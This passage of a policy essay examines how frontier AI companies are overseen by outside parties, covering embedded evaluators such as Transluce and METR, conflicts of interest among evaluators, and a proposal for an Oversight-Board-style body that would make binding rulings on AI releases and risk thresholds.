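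It is too early to credit the programme with any change. Transluce calls its pilot a first step, and Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight. GovAI's researchers recommend continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, which is much more than a six-week visit provides.

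A November report by the evaluator METR on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. This is an example of the pressure route in the first section's model, which depends on evaluators' right to publish.

### The evaluators' own independence

An evaluator that refuses OpenAI's money may still not be independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of these organisations get their money from charities whose billionaire donors also invest in AI companies. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would feel about oil companies if their inspectors had similar ties.

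The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, but it is weaker evidence about the findings, since he doesn't show that any evaluator softened a report. The obvious alternatives also have problems, because direct payment by the company creates a closer tie and government funding depends on politics. Many people who know how to test these models have worked at the companies that make them, so banning former employees would exclude much of the expertise.

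Bak-Coleman's second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), makes more specific complaints about AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which Transluce will use in its report. The article found that the standard's checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs or pending offers. One member of METR's team was discussing a job at Anthropic while assessing it, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, but the checklist needs another question to catch such cases. Scientific journals commonly ask about several past years, and one that Bak-Coleman cites asks about the previous 48 months.

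Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and its rival OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic still holds its stake. OpenAI's programme rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods could deal with some of these problems if OpenAI and the evaluators apply them strictly.

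An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to regulate. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not agreed on the details. Its staff might naturally wonder how a harsh first report would affect the second. The Oversight Board faces a similar problem whenever its funding is up for renewal. But Transluce has a reputation to protect, because it founded and chairs the Forum that published the conditions, and other evaluators would notice if it went easy on OpenAI.

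### An Oversight Board for AI

Yoshino and Lemos propose a more powerful body for AI companies, modelled on their own. It would have irrevocable funding and choose its own members, who would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms. The company could remove them only for cause. The body would make some binding decisions and some recommendations and publish its reasons, and the company would respond publicly to both the decisions and the recommendations. The body would judge the company by standards that managers couldn't change for convenience, such as human rights law or the company's own earlier commitments.

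No body at Anthropic or OpenAI comes close to meeting all these conditions. OpenAI's committee can halt a release but does not routinely publish its reasons. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and have no general power to rule on products. The evaluators will publish, but OpenAI decides what they can see and approves Transluce's staff.

An obvious objection is that such a body would be too slow. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to clearing it for release in less than four weeks, and even the Oversight Board's expedited procedure can take 30 days. A slow body is useless if the company can release the model while the body deliberates. Making the company wait gives it a strong reason to hand over information quickly, but also puts the body under enormous pressure to approve.

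The body might do better to rule on the thresholds instead of on each model. Companies revise the documents that set them much less often than they release models, so the body would have time to consider evidence and argument. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would have been a good case for it.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI companies than for social media companies. The Oversight Board can usually describe a disputed post without causing much harm, but a full explanation of why a model is dangerous might help someone attack a hospital. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation, so publishing more can't replace deep, secure access for auditors. A body could publish its decision and main reasons and keep the dangerous details in an annex for regulators. Someone independent of the company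 would have to decide which details qualify, because the company could otherwise use the annex to hide embarrassing information.

The members would also need technical help. A lawyer can form a sensible opinion about a post, but may not be able to tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good. Drug trials solve this by giving the monitoring committee its own statistician. Embedded evaluators could do the same job for an AI body, which would give their findings more weight than they have now. Technical experts shouldn't fill every seat, however, because deciding how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question.

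The hardest objection is that a panel can examine a post before ruling on it, whereas a ruling on a model depends on a forecast of what millions of people might do with it. If the panel misjudges a post, Meta mishandles that post and any identical ones. A mistake about a model could contribute to a disaster, or keep a useful medical or security tool from everyone who needs it. Human rights law offers a good deal of guidance on political speech but very little on whether a 1% chance of a serious cyberattack is acceptable.

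Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, but a company told to shelve its best model might lose billions of dollars, and it would probably not keep a voluntary promise made years earlier to comply. A body with that power would need firmer backing, such as a law, a charter provision that managers can't remove, or terms that a state attorney general can enforce.

An AI company could start by letting an outside panel make binding rulings on smaller decisions, such as whether an account was wrongly banned or whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager broke the company's published rules. These cases resemble the ones the Oversight Board already handles, and the panel could safely publish most of its reasons. The panel would also share the Board's main weakness, which is that the company would still make its largest decisions without the panel's consent.
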